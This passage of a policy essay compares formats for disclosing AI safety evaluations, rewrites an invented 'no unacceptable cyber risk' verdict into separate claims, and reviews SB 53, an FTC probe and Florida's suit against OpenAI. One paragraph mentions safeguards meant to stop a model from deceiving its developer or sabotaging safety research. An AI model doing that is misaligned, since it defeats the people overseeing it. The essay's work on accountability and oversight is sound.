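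*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on assumptions. Developers usually reason that if evaluators can't get a model to do a practice task, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. This follows only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm and have drawn out its best performance, and if a model that fails the practice task would also fail the real one. Suppose a model can't take over a simulated network but could get into a hospital's systems by tricking staff into revealing their passwords. The practice task would then give false reassurance, even if the evaluators ran it perfectly.

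Claims about future models need seven more assumptions. One is that certain warning signs must appear before a dangerous ability does, and another is that they appear early enough for someone to notice them and stop.

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at MIRI, want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions and have outside experts review them. They want development to halt if the justification is inadequate. They also think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for models that act on their own, so a strict regulator would have to halt a lot of development. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a model is safe. Someone who worries more about delay could accept the list of assumptions but reject the halt. The paper doesn't report testing the format on any developer's documents.

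A developer could state every assumption and still leave out who ran the test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators report their expertise and background, the access and time they had, how the developer chose them, and who paid them, as well as the usual description of the test and its limitations. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for thorough information.

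The reports' average score was 0.86. They scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers selection and payment. Only three reports addressed integrity, mostly by describing contracts with the people whose performance was compared with the model's. No report stated what would make its results out of date, such as substantial further training. Google DeepMind published both the highest-scoring report (1.44) and one of the weaker ones (0.56), so how open a company is doesn't fully explain the differences.

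These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was. A report that explains why nobody reviewed it gets full marks for review. The sample also predates the much longer system cards of 2026, which might score higher.

Another problem with long forms is that few people fill them in. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) avoid this by assembling the cards automatically from existing databases. They applied the method to about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

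Some of these gaps may exist only because the databases missed settings that developers published elsewhere. Such omissions are less likely to explain the lack of independent checks. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Among 181 sets of results from several organisations, about half contained scores that differed by more than the 5% margin Ghosh and colleagues allow.

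Both of these formats describe tests, whereas *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) examines how a company gets from tests to a decision. The framework has eight categories, including the threat scenario, the threshold, the risk that remains after safeguards, and who can challenge the conclusion. A reviewer rates each category from 0 to 4, and the weighted ratings add up to a score out of 100. A separate label shows how far outsiders can check the evidence, because a document can be well organised even if all its evidence is secret.

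Samadi scored only one passage, OpenAI's promise to publish information about its test results when it makes a major release. It got 61 out of 100, with medium confidence. Equal weights would barely change the score, to 62.5, but changing the safeguards rating by one step would move it by 4.5 points, and no second reviewer checked whether they would choose the same ratings. Because the passage is a promise about disclosure, the trial doesn't show how well the method works on a claim that a model is safe. Samadi, who describes the framework as a portfolio piece, warns that companies could game it by mentioning all eight categories without producing better evidence.

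| Format | Tried on | Most useful for showing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and Justify | No documents | Why a model that fails a test might still be dangerous | Who gains from release |
| Audit Cards | 20 evaluation reports | Who ran the test, with what access and incentives | Whether the threshold was reasonable |
| Evaluation Cards | About 102,000 results | Whether anyone could repeat or compare a score | How the score affected a release |
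| Samadi's audit | One passage | How evidence led to a decision | Who gains from release |

None of the four has a main category for the mistake that the authors most wanted to avoid. This omission is serious because the verdict can depend on which mistake that was. Staufer and colleagues come closest by asking evaluators to justify their choices, but an evaluator could justify the choice of a benchmark at length without mentioning the consequences of being wrong.

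### Rewriting a verdict

Suppose a developer announces: "Testing found that the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk." Suppose also that the test consisted of 10 attempts to take over a simulated company network, and that none succeeded. (Both the statement and the result are invented.)

The announcement presents a decision as a test result. Testing can find that a model failed ten times, but someone has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the sentence leaves that person out. "Cyber risk" also includes password theft, fraud and much else that the developer didn't test. An honest version needs at least three sentences:

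| Type of claim | Rewritten sentence | How someone could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "We gave the model 10 attempts to take over a simulated company network with no active defenders, and it succeeded in none." | Check the records or repeat the test |
| Inference | "With 95% confidence, the model's true success rate on that network is between 0% and 31%, but we don't know how it would do against real companies." | Run more attempts or use a more realistic network |
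| Value judgment | "We consider this risk acceptable, given how much the model helps people who repair software." | Argue about whose losses and benefits should count |

Four more sentences would cover the rest of what a reader needs: "Our safety team decided before the test that a single success would stop the release. We were more worried about withholding a useful tool than about missing a low success rate. Two of our seven reviewers wanted another 90 attempts first. We will earn money from the release."

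The new version uses the same evidence as the original but is less reassuring, because it shows that the developer accepted a risk it had barely measured. The two dissenters also had a point, since 100 attempts without a success would have lowered the upper limit from 31% to 3.6%. If the developer had other reasons for confidence, such as the model never getting past the first few steps, it could add them to the second sentence, where outsiders could check them.

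The measurement still involves some value judgments after the sentences are separated, such as the choices to run 10 attempts and to leave out defenders. But a reader who sees those choices can ask about them, and can accept the first two sentences while rejecting the third.

### What the law says about misleading claims

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the models that take the most computing power to train from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both bans, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces, exempt statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances.

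The bans are narrower than they sound. Under the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a model can't help human hackers therefore seems to fall outside the first ban, even if thousands of criminals could use the model. The second ban might still apply if the claim concerned the company's compliance with its framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty clause names only large developers. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

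A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard California's new AI safety law may be to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the model, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and it saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it judged that the model couldn't. It admitted that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on proxy measures.

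OpenAI denied breaking the law but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A policy expert at the advocacy group Encode found the wording clear. If it is ambiguous, OpenAI could more easily argue that it claimed compliance in good faith, so a vague framework may also protect a company's statements about it. But the exemption covers only statements, and the law separately penalises a company that fails to follow its framework. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

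The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, may also be looking at safety claims. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed an investigation of AI companies over possible "unfair or deceptive acts" and harm to consumers. It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to know what the companies told customers as well as what their models did. But these reports don't identify any safety claim that the FTC considers false. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that, as of 1 October,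 the FTC hadn't said whether it had found a violation.

Consumer protection law can cover claims about ordinary harms that SB 53 leaves out. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune (2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies partly on the defendants' public statements. PPC Land (2026) reports that it includes claims of deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The state still has to prove these allegations.

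All these rules are probably easier to apply to measurements than to value judgments. If a company reports no successes in 10 attempts when there were three, the records can prove it wrong. It's much harder to prove that a risk was not "acceptable" or "low". A company that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose vague words. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring companies to state the measurement, the inference and the decision separately.

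### The limits of disclosure

A long disclosure may have few readers. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level, which is a good argument against relying on a 200-page system card. The rewritten statement above has only about 110 words. Ghosh and colleagues offer two views of each record, one with full technical detail and one in plain language for people such as regulators. The plain version might read, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People they interviewed liked it, though nobody has systematically tested whether readers understand results better this way.

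Framing matters more in short statements, because an author who can mention only a few things will be tempted to choose the flattering ones. A fixed list of items to disclose helps prevent this, but completing it takes evaluators time. An evaluator with as little time as SecureBio had for Astra might reasonably prefer running another test to writing a better report.

Security is a stronger objection to some disclosures than to others. Barnett and Thiergart would withhold assumptions that could alert attackers to new methods, and readers can understand a safety verdict without seeing a working exploit. A hacker would gain little from knowing who set the threshold, how many reviewers disagreed or which mistake they feared. But a company that lists everything it didn't test may show attackers where its defences are weakest. SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise: developers may redact details,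 but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, and companies could more easily abuse that provision.

If two developers have the same test result, and one publishes the seven-sentence version while the other announces that testing found no unacceptable risk, customers may well choose the second. A ban on misleading statements could make this worse if lawyers conclude that saying as little as possible is safest. The best remedy is to require the same disclosures from every developer. SB 53 partly does this. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside involvement, and to justify any major change to their frameworks within 30 days. But they don't have to report margins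 of error or dissent, and their assessments of risks from models they use internally go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests.

Withholding safety information also carries legal risks. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, a charge that would be harder to make against a company that had published its warnings.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, because even a perfect statement doesn't give its readers a say in how much risk the developer accepts. Samadi makes the related point, in the essay on system cards, that the company being judged still controls the document. Someone who learns that a developer accepted a success rate of up to 31% can object, but the developer can ignore them. Customers can buy a different model, but that doesn't protect a patient at a hospital that criminals might attack with this one. Disclosure is therefore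 most useful to people who already have some power over the developer, such as legislators, regulators and large customers, and it can't replace the public role in setting risk limits.
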